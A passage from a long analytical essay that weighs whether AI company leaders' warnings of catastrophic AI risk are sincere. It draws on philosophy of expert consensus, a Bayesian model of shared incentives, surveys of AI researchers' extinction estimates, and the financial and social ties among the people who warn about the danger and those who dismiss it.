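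The pledges by Anthropic's founders are the largest sacrifice in dollars. Fortune reported in October that each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company was worth more than $2 trillion at its debut, so a founder with a hypothetical 1% stake would give away more than $16 billion and keep more than $4 billion.

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their fortunes weaken the theory that Amodei warns of catastrophe to get rich, but less than they seem to. A founder with $4 billion left is still rich. The pledges also don't reduce the founders' control, because they can give the shares away without losing their deciding vote, as Fortune noted. And someone who plans to give a fortune away may want it to be as large as possible, to do more good with it. That motive would be unselfish, but it would create the same temptation to believe whatever supports a high share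 price.

The pledges also have little to do with AI. Many billionaires who have never worried about superintelligence have promised to give away most of their money, and a founder who thought the warnings were nonsense might do the same out of generosity or to be admired. A pledge costs little until the donor keeps it, so an insincere founder would make one before the listing, enjoy the praise, and put off the gifts. Founders could remove that suspicion by transferring the shares soon to charities that sell them promptly and have no further stake in Anthropic's success.

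## How much does agreement among people with different incentives add?

An AI executive's statements and sacrifices give some evidence about their sincerity, but always leave room for doubt. People who take the warnings seriously often answer that executives aren't the only ones giving them. If professors, former employees and rival companies all say much the same thing, the same financial motive can hardly explain all of their warnings. Philosophers have studied when this kind of argument works, though mostly with scientists in mind.

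### A consensus about passive smoking

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asked when outsiders who can't check a claim may infer that it is true because researchers agree on it. Researchers might agree because they know the answer, but they might also have made the same lucky guess, share a prejudice, or have decided for political reasons to take the same public position. Miller argues that agreement supports a claim when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He calls such agreement a knowledge-based consensus.

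He thinks knowledge is the best explanation for agreement when three conditions all hold, each a matter of degree. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing on the same thing. Their evidence must come from varied methods and all seem to support the same conclusion. They must also be socially diverse, differing in employer, politics, sex and anything else that might bias them.

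The need for shared standards is easy to overlook. According to one analysis that Miller cites, countries at the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo could agree on a consensus document partly because it left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. Similarly, people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in three could both sign a statement about the "risk" of extinction.

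Varied evidence matters because each method has its own faults. If several types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably in the sample and not in the lenses. Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that social diversity is still necessary, even though one might expect varied evidence to expose a biased researcher.

Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. (In reality it does.) Epidemiologists find no significant correlation between the disease and breathing other people's smoke. Other researchers analyze the smoke and find signs that a chemical reaction in the open air makes it less carcinogenic. The studies don't seem to share any dubious assumption, so a mistake in one method wouldn't explain the results of another. So far, the scientists' knowledge looks like the best explanation of their agreement.

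Then you learn that tobacco companies helped fund all the studies, directly or indirectly. The data and methods haven't changed, but there is now a better explanation of the agreement. The industry may have given leading researchers incentives to produce evidence that suited it, and this evidence may have convinced the rest of the field. Before trusting the consensus, Miller would want it to include researchers from the public and private sectors, people with different financial ties, and both smokers and non-smokers.

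In this story, most of the scientists may never have taken money from a tobacco company. They read the published studies and drew a reasonable conclusion. Someone who checked each scientist for conflicts of interest would find none for most of them and would still be misled.

Anyone would expect tobacco money to bias research on smoking, so we know to look for people who don't receive it. Miller thinks diversity also protects against influences that nobody expects. He compares this to a clinical trial, which has to control for factors that doctors know about, such as age and sex, and for factors they haven't thought of. The comparison slightly overstates the protection diversity gives, because a trial deals with unknown factors by assigning patients to treatments at random, and nobody assigns people to professions or opinions that way. A group can include many nationalities and employers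 and still share a habit of mind that no one has thought to check.

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, doubts that social diversity is necessary. According to Miller's summary in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks researchers can prevent biased interpretations by assessing all the available evidence with more rigorous methods, and that diversity is useful mainly because it tends to help them do this. He may be right about what researchers should do. But most outsiders can't reassess epidemiological studies of lung cancer, though they can find out who paid for them.

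If a consensus fails Miller's test, the agreement gives outsiders no additional reason to accept the claim, but the claim may still be true. The researchers' own reasons could be excellent, and a chemist with no ties to the tobacco industry could check them by repeating the work on smoke.

### False agreement without a conspiracy

Aviezer Tucker, whose account Miller builds on, looks at the people who agree rather than at their evidence. In Miller's summary, Tucker requires that nobody has forced them to agree, that they are numerous, and that no shared bias, interest or ideology could explain the agreement within any subgroup. The Soviet biologists who agreed with Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt fail the first requirement, because the state could send dissenters to the Gulag.

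Tucker compares the ideal group to a controlled experiment. If the people in a test group have nothing in common except the drug they took, the drug probably caused whatever happened to all of them. If people who agree have nothing in common except access to the facts, the facts probably caused the agreement. But a handful of people will nearly always have something else in common. Tucker wrote that "small groups can never be sufficiently heterogeneous to exclude hidden biases," as quoted in the Vridar blog post *How to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025).

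Miller objects that people with different biases can agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Palmer, a prominent scientist, had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and that theory's supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies sold patented acid-reducing medicines that patients had to keep taking, while a single course of antibiotics would have cured them. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won the Nobel Prize.

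Deference to Palmer, an idea about acid and a wish for profit were different influences that all favored the same mistake. Tucker thinks such coincidences become very unlikely as the number of separate biases grows. Miller answers that Tucker makes them look unlikely by counting only complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all 100 will believe it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 will is nearly 99%. This example gives Miller only limited support, because it assumes influences strong enough to persuade almost anyone. If each person had a 50% chance of believing the claim, agreement among 90 would be practically impossible. The ulcer case shows that strong influences sometimes do favor the same belief, but anyone who suspects this of another group needs to say what the influences are.

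People can also have an interest in agreeing, whatever the conclusion. In 1956 the U.S. National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historical research Miller describes, they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and they believed the public couldn't cope well with scientific uncertainty.

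### What a second opinion adds

Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), worked out how much a listener learns when a second person agrees with the first. He began with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Likewise, hearing a rumor from four people shouldn't make it more credible if all four repeated it uncritically.

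Suppose that X already believes a claim and Y then agrees. Goldman's reasoning implies that Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the following ratio:

P(Y agrees, if X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, if X believes the claim and it is false)

For a follower who always agrees, this ratio is 1 / 1, so the odds stay the same. They also stay the same if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8 / 0.8 is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% when X is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds.

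So we should ask whether Y would have caught X's mistake. Y might have done so by running a separate experiment or seeing the event personally. But Goldman doesn't require Y to be completely separate from X, so Y could also listen to X's reasons, think of objections X had missed, and agree only after answering them.

This is compatible with Miller's point that people who work together often know more than they would separately, because they divide up the work and criticize one another's results. Agreement between two researchers who argue every day may be much better evidence than agreement between two strangers who have each read the same newspaper.

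In *When experts disagree*, David Coady thinks Goldman's principle about people who aren't independent is not true in general, and he finds the examples of the guru and the rumor unconvincing. One possible difficulty is that followers choose whom to follow. If a careful person picked this guru out of twenty because the guru's earlier predictions had come true, that choice is some evidence that the guru is worth hearing. But someone who chose this way isn't following blindly, and would have been less likely to follow a guru who was usually wrong. The case is therefore a reason not to call people blind followers too quickly, but it doesn't change the calculation.

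Goldman also advises listeners to look for interests and biases, partly because they are among the easier things for a layperson to discover. He cites 1999 research by Friedberg and colleagues on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may not all be bias, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Even so, ten favorable studies funded by drug companies are clearly less reassuring than ten funded by ten unrelated sponsors.

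Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field than about the bias a fee might give one expert. Researchers competing for grants may get used to overstating the strength of their evidence, and an outsider who asks a second researcher in the field will hear the same overstatement.

### When everyone has the same reason to warn

This example of a common incentive again uses invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that a shared incentive makes every member of a group warn of a danger whether or not it is real. Without that incentive, each member judges independently and has a 70% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 35% chance if it isn't. A listener hears every member warn but can't tell whether the incentive exists.

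For two people, the chance that both warn is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.745 if the danger is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35² = 0.561 if it isn't. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of people. Its last column is for a listener who started at even odds on the danger.

| People who all warn | Ratio if they are certainly independent | Ratio with a 50% chance of a shared incentive | Chance, after the warnings, that the incentive exists |
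|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.26 | 66% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 77% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.03 | 99% |

Warnings from ten people would be overwhelming evidence if the people were independent, but they are almost no evidence if the people may have a common incentive. They are then weaker evidence than warnings from only two such people. A listener who began with a 10% estimate of the danger should raise it to about 13% after hearing two of them, but should stay close to 10% after hearing ten.

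More agreement can count for less because honest, independent people seldom agree completely. If each of ten such people has a 0.7 chance of warning about a real danger, the chance that all ten warn is only about 3%. The incentive would produce ten warnings every time, whether or not the danger is real. So a listener who hears all ten learns mainly that the incentive probably exists, and warnings that people would have given anyway are not evidence of the danger. But as with a single speaker who gains by warning, the ratio never falls below 1, so the warnings never count as evidence against the danger.

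*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. It took the error rates of eyewitnesses from earlier experiments and added a small chance that the line-up was biased, for example because the police chose other participants who didn't match the description of the culprit. In a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect whether or not he was guilty. If one line-up in ten thousand was biased, ten witnesses who all picked the suspect were weaker evidence of guilt than three who did. If one in a hundred was biased, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

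The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this result. According to the Talmud, its judges had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if they all voted to convict. Such cases ordinarily had 23 judges, and in the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses leave the probability of guilt barely above chance.

The 50% chance in the example is high, and people will dispute the figure for any particular group, but even a much smaller chance greatly weakens the evidence. With a 1% chance of a shared incentive, the ratio peaks at about 11.6 with five people, then declines as more people agree. Five people who were certainly independent would give a ratio of 32. The assumption that the incentive completely overrides people's judgment matters more than the exact chance. If people under its influence would still be slightly more likely to warn of a real danger than of an imaginary one,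 Gunn and colleagues' analysis implies that a large enough group would eventually become convincing again.

A little disagreement can therefore make a group more persuasive. If three of the four people in the example warn and the fourth doesn't, the incentive can't exist, since it would have made all four warn. The ratio is then about 3.7, three times what it was when all four agreed. The improvement is smaller if the incentive makes each person warn only 95% of the time. Three warnings out of four then give a ratio of about 2.1, compared with about 1.3 for four out of four.

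In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Finnur Dellsén argues that a little dissent can make a scientific consensus more credible, because scientists sometimes conform to the majority in their field. In the early twentieth century, for example, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays," a form of radiation that didn't exist, after the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered them. Scientists who tend to adopt the majority view will usually end up unanimous, so some dissent is a sign that they don't just copy one another. Of the climate research papers that took a position on human-caused warming, 97.1% endorsed it, and Dellsén thinks the remaining 2.9% should often make a layperson more confident in the theory. He limits the argument to questions on which experts could plausibly be wrong, which excludes questions like whether the earth is round.

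### Separate and opposed incentives

Now suppose the four people form two pairs, and each pair has an independent 50% chance of sharing an incentive. Each pair's warnings give a ratio of 1.33, so the two pairs together give 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.76, compared with 1.22 when all four might share one incentive. Ten people in five such pairs would reach about 4.1, compared with 1.03 for ten people in a single group.

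This is the benefit of diversity of incentives, meaning how much the people who agree differ in what they stand to gain or lose by agreeing. The benefit is real but modest. A warning from one person who certainly has no incentive to warn doubles the odds of danger. In this example, that warning is stronger evidence than the warnings of both pairs combined, or of any number of people in the original group. It takes ten people with five different incentives to match two people who have none.

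Separate incentives help so little because they can still favor the same answer, as they did with ulcers. Agreement is stronger evidence when the incentives are opposed. A house buyer gains by saying that the roof leaks, because that may lower the price, and the seller loses by saying so. If they both say that it leaks, it very probably does, because whichever answer they agree on, one of them had an interest in saying the opposite.

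Suppose someone in the numerical example has an opposed incentive, which has a 50% chance of keeping them quiet whether or not the danger is real. They warn half as often as someone with no incentive, so the chance of a warning is 0.35 if the danger is real and 0.175 if it isn't. The ratio is still 2. A listener doesn't have to discount the warning, because an incentive to keep quiet can't have caused it. Combined with a warning from one person who may have an incentive to warn, it gives a ratio of 1.26 × 2, or about 2.5. Warnings from two people who may each have a separate incentive to warn would give only 1.26 × 1.26, or about 1.6.

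Most of the strength of that agreement comes from the reluctant person, just as the seller's admission is much stronger evidence about the roof than the buyer's complaint. The agreement would be even stronger evidence if what people lose by warning mainly silenced those who weren't sure of the danger, as it did in the earlier example of a single speaker.

People with opposed incentives on one question can share an incentive on another. Two companies that compete for the same customers each want customers to prefer their own product, but both gain when investors think their industry will be enormously important. To judge whether their agreement on a particular claim is surprising, one therefore has to ask what each would gain or lose if people believed it.

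### What people with different incentives can still share

The buyer and the seller could also both be wrong about the roof, because they have read the same inspector's report. Their opposed interests are good reason to think neither is lying. But if the inspector confused the house with the one next door, they will sincerely agree on a mistake.

The calculation for a shared incentive also applies to a shared mistake. Ten people might have warned regardless of the truth because somebody paid them, or because they all relied on the same faulty forecast. Different incentives protect only against the first problem. Goldman notes that people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

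Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, studied how much confidence a listener gains when reports from independent, partly reliable sources fit together. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, explain that in Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, a reliable witness reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers as if by flipping a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind of witness is speaking, so has to revise opinions about the claim and the witness together.

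Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true and each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable. When the first witness asserts the claim, its probability rises to 56%, but the listener's trust in the witness falls to 38%, because a reliable witness probably wouldn't have said something so unlikely. If a second, independent witness agrees, the claim's probability rises to 79% and trust in the first witness rises to 53%. A third raises these figures to 92% and 61%.

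In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, Lydia McGrew (2025) argues that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility that one of them lost, but that some improbable reports don't reduce a witness's credibility at all. If a friend tells you which of ten million tickets won a fair lottery, you have no reason to trust your friend less, even though that ticket had a tiny chance of winning. The report was improbable only because it was so specific. Extinction by AI, however, seems improbable to many people because nothing like it has ever happened. A speaker who loses credibility by warning of it could regain some if others reached the same conclusion independently.

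Agreement can be stronger evidence when the details are surprising. In *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann discuss why several independent witnesses are sometimes more convincing when their story is less plausible. If three strangers each say that a bank robber wore a dark coat, they may all be guessing, but they are unlikely to have all invented the same green top hat. This works only if the strangers are independent. If all three saw a television report that mentioned the hat, they could easily have picked up the detail there.

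Independence is usually a matter of degree. François Claveau explains that, for Bovens and Hartmann, evidence is varied to the extent that its sources don't share potential reasons for being unreliable. His example is OPERA, a 2011 physics experiment that seemed to show that particles called neutrinos had traveled faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, used its own detector and found that they hadn't. OPERA's team eventually traced the problem to a loose cable. ICARUS could reveal that error because it didn't use the cable. But both experiments measured neutrinos from the same beam, so a fault in the beam could have made both results wrong.

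A shared education can have a similar effect, and ordinary people seem to understand this. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people to imagine three economists who were each certain that the stock market would crash within six months. Participants trusted the first economist less after the prediction, then more as the others agreed, as they should under the model. When they learned that all three had studied at the same school and followed the same economic theories, they became less confident in the prediction and in the economists, especially if the school had a bad reputation. When the prediction was more plausible, that Norway's salmon population would grow, learning about the shared background reduced confidence only if the school had a bad reputation. Newspaper readers rarely find out where the experts they read about studied or whose work persuaded them.

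A social circle is harder to assess than a school. Friends pass on useful evidence, but they also make some opinions embarrassing to hold. A professor and an executive may have different sources of income and still have taken their ideas from the same few books and discussed them at the same dinners. The professor's agreement adds something if the professor would have objected to a bad argument at those dinners, but much less if objecting would have meant losing friends.

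### Questions to ask about any group that agrees

- Do the members mean the same thing by the claim, including how likely the event is and how soon it might happen?
- What would each of them lose by saying the opposite, in money, standing or friends?
- Does anyone in the group lose by agreeing, or at least gain nothing?
- Where did each of them get their evidence, and could one mistake have misled them all?
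- If the claim were false, which of them would have been in a position to notice?
- Has anybody with the same incentives disagreed in public, and what happened to that person?
- If the agreement itself counts for little, how good is the evidence behind it?

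## Who agrees about catastrophic AI risk, who does not, and what does each stand to gain?

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the chance that AI will destroy humanity or cause a similarly bad outcome. Many of them work at universities and own no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, so a wish to raise those companies' share prices can't explain their estimates. Something else they have in common may still explain them.

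### What AI researchers answer

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who published the survey, reported that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome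 as bad as extinction.

The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in 2026 but uses answers from 2024. Alexander reports that over half of the researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and that 72% wanted safety research prioritized more. The share giving at least a 10% chance may have risen only slightly since 2023, when it was already 51% on one version of the question.

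People who are frightened of AI might be more willing to answer such a survey, and only 15% of those invited in 2023 did. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not danger. AI Impacts also paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, about 6% to 8% of all those invited would still have answered 10% or more (15% of 38%, and 15% of 51%).

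Grace also found a median of 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to how machines smarter than humans would affect society, so activists didn't produce that figure. But many of the answers therefore came from people who had hardly considered the matter, and some of them may have said 5% just because they couldn't rule extinction out. Grace doesn't regard the answers as reliable forecasts, but she rightly thinks they refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction.

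*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, seems to show little concern about existential risk. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named it. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). The total is at most 12% even if it includes everyone who mentioned controlling AI, superintelligence, unspecified safety fears or a loss of human agency. And 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

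Both surveys can be right, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction this century may still worry most about fake videos before the next election. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. These objections are a good reason not to rely on the 5%. But asking people only for their top worry is also flawed, because it leaves out their other fears.

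Each team also has a stake in its result. AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk, and its survey is its best-known work. The London researchers study the public's role in science, and they concluded that the public should have a larger role in AI. The two teams have disagreed over response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4%, which is roughly the share of the 99,516 invitations that produced usable answers (4,260).

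### University and company researchers

Researchers in industry mostly sound no more alarmed than those at universities, which is evidence against the idea that working for a company makes researchers exaggerate the danger. In the 2023 survey, both groups gave a median of at least 5%. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% in the London survey was about the same in both groups. Researchers at companies were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. However, "industry" includes many companies besides the few that issue the warnings.

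*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do.

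Company researchers may know better, because they see models that nobody outside their companies has used. They may also own shares that would become very valuable if the growth came. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and the sample leans toward people who already took the subject seriously. Only 25 of 182 people invited agreed to talk, and Field's team found ten of them through other participants or contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers.

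Professors can also gain from warning of catastrophe, because a frightening technology makes their field seem important and can bring in grants. But AI researchers have promised too much before, and funding dried up in the "AI winters." An academic who attended a safety nonprofit's event in October 2026 wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that this history had made university researchers wary of speculating about the future. A professor who predicts extinction therefore risks looking foolish to colleagues, though the risk is probably smaller than it was ten years ago. The same academic now finds it hard to name a task that researchers feel sure AI won't manage soon.

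Opinion may have shifted further since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. However, someone could favor a slowdown because of jobs or hacking, without expecting a catastrophe.

### People who left

Alexander's list of independent witnesses begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google, where he had spent ten years. Google bought his startup in 2013 for a reported $44 million.

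Hinton was 75 and already wealthy when he left in 2023, so he gave up a few years' salary at most. He hardly needed the attention either, since he already had the Turing Award, and his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was for work he had done decades earlier. His warning is valuable mainly because he changed his mind. He had worked on neural networks for most of his life without much fear of them, and he became alarmed when he saw what large language models could do. Someone who founds an AI company out of concern about the risk can't have become concerned that way. Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%.

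Bengio stayed at his university in Montreal, where he had no company shares to forfeit. His warnings have brought him influence. He has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI and started with about $30 million from donors. Some of those donors already feared AI, so Bengio would have trouble keeping their support if he decided the danger was small. Still, a scientist of his standing could surely have made far more money at one of the companies he criticizes.

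Daniel Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. When he quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. About a month later, after the press exposed the policy, OpenAI said it would not take back shares former employees had already earned. He probably kept most or all of the money, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, and the loss he expected is what bears on his sincerity. He now runs the AI Futures Project and is one of the best-known forecasters of AI disaster. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at around 80%, and he would lose much of his audience if he lowered that estimate to 2%.

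It is less certain what Jacob Coxon gave up. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Employees who resign usually lose the shares they haven't yet earned and keep the rest, so Coxon may still have owned some of Anthropic when it went public ten weeks later. He certainly gained an audience. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of his posts, which had 24.1 million views within two days.

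In that post, Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to sound sensible. If the warnings were advertising, staff should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Outsiders can't easily learn how staff talk to each other, but Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He could hardly have misunderstood what people told him, although he may have talked mostly to those who shared his fears.

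Others with inside knowledge soon backed him. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

All these people are famous partly for their warnings. Many others have left AI companies to join a competitor, start a business or retire, and reporters seldom ask them about extinction. So although a few prominent resignations are good evidence that those who resigned were sincere, we can infer little from them about how many insiders agree.

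### People who stayed

*AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development. They mostly share their employers' financial interests, so their signatures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Many of them would also find their work more pleasant if AI development slowed.

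Some employees have gone further than their companies would probably like. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's own safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (*Who Can Say No?* (2026)). His estimate could be an advertisement for powerful AI, but he was also admitting, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that the company can't yet do what it says it exists to do.

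### People and companies that play the danger down

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. If the timing of Amodei's early remarks helps clear him of promoting Anthropic, the same test should apply to LeCun, who dismissed these fears long before he had a startup. But he had a stake then too, because he led AI research at Facebook, now Meta, from 2013. His new company is betting that language models are a dead end, so he gains if investors think his competitors' models are too limited to threaten anyone.

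Marc Andreessen's interests are more mixed than his attack on a cartel of AI companies suggests. His firm backs startups but has also invested in OpenAI, and he joined Meta's board in 2008. The New York Times reported in late 2025 that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, still held stakes in hundreds of technology companies that his policies might help. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sells the chips that nearly every AI developer needs. A slowdown would reduce his sales, and limits on exports to China, which Amodei supports, have already reduced them. In January 2026 Huang complained that constant doomsday talk was scaring people away from investing in AI. His complaint counts against the view that the warnings attract investors, because Nvidia eventually receives a large share of the money invested in AI. But Huang wasn't reporting a measurement, and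 he had other reasons to be annoyed with Amodei.

Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and Meta later published the weights of many of its models, a decision that would have been hard to defend if it had thought they were dangerous. By 2025 he was aiming for superintelligence and wrote that it would raise new safety concerns, but he has never warned about AI in terms nearly as strong as Amodei's.

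Most leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models have warned of catastrophe at some point, though technology companies in general most often say little. Google DeepMind's leaders and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its own models two days after Amodei's essay in September 2026. Nvidia and Meta play the danger down. The chief executives of Apple and Amazon did not sign the statement, but that doesn't mean they deny the danger. Some defenders of the warnings argue that they can't be an industry strategy because most large technology companies play the danger down, but the record doesn't quite support that premise.

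Companies' statements about AI risk tend to match what they sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models' weights secret, warn of danger. The company that sells chips, the one that has given away weights, and the investor in startups are more dismissive. Self-interest alone could explain this, or people may choose businesses that suit their beliefs. Either way, Huang's reassurance should be discounted as much as Altman's alarm. He would probably say that AI is safe whether or not it was, so his saying so should barely lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

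Trump's stake is partly political, since OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to a group that supports him. But calling the danger a hoax was not an obvious way to win votes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If Trump believed the polls, his position could count as testimony against his electoral interest.

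His administration's other argument doesn't deny the danger, so an official who privately thought the risk was 20% could still make it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Critics who distrust the companies and fear the technology

Fight for the Future, an American group that campaigns against surveillance, responded to Amodei's essay two days after it appeared with its *Statement* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, called AI executives' belief that they are best placed to write AI policy "horseshit." She said that nobody can trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should take seriously their claim to be building something dangerous.

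Greer wants strict rules that hold AI companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm, without undermining open-source models or protecting the largest companies. Unlike many critics, she judges the danger separately from the remedy. Richard Seymour and Paris Marx, for example, share her distrust of the executives but reject the extinction warnings.

Fight for the Future depends on donations, and a larger threat gives people more reason to donate. But it has campaigned for years against the industry's power, and calling the warnings a sales pitch would have been simpler and probably popular with its supporters. Its agreement that AI is dangerous therefore adds evidence that another executive's agreement wouldn't.

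It adds less about extinction. The dangers Greer lists include people using AI to kill one another and harm by swarms of AI agents, and she describes a threat to "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself." Many people who think extinction by AI is a fantasy could agree with that. She also gives no evidence of her own about what future models will do, and recommends listening to independent experts.

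### Funders, friends and ideas in common

Many of the people and organizations that warn of catastrophe have taken money from the same few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported AI Impacts, Bengio's LawZero and the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement. Another donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has funded much other work on AI risk. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

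The personal ties are even closer. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic and became its president. Karnofsky, now her husband, joined the company in 2025.

People also move between AI companies and the organizations that are supposed to check them. METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, grew out of a nonprofit Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free model access and computing credits.

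Karpf worries that evaluators will want jobs at Anthropic, which would give them a reason to go easy on the company. But evaluators who joined METR because they fear AI might instead see danger too readily. A METR finding that embarrasses a company METR depends on is therefore unlikely to come from a wish to please, and a finding that a model is less capable than people feared is unlikely to come from the staff's anxieties.

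Shared reading may make people's judgments about AI risk less independent than shared financial interests do. Before a 2026 gathering of AI safety leaders, the organizers circulated memos about the risks, and some participants read them before answering a survey. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one critic argued that several widely read memos had steered people toward the danger of AI-enabled takeovers by humans. An organizer replied that participants had voted on which memos deserved attention, and that some memos making that case had received many votes. The vote may show that participants already found the argument convincing. Even so, 59 or 500 people who have read the same memos are not that many independent judges.

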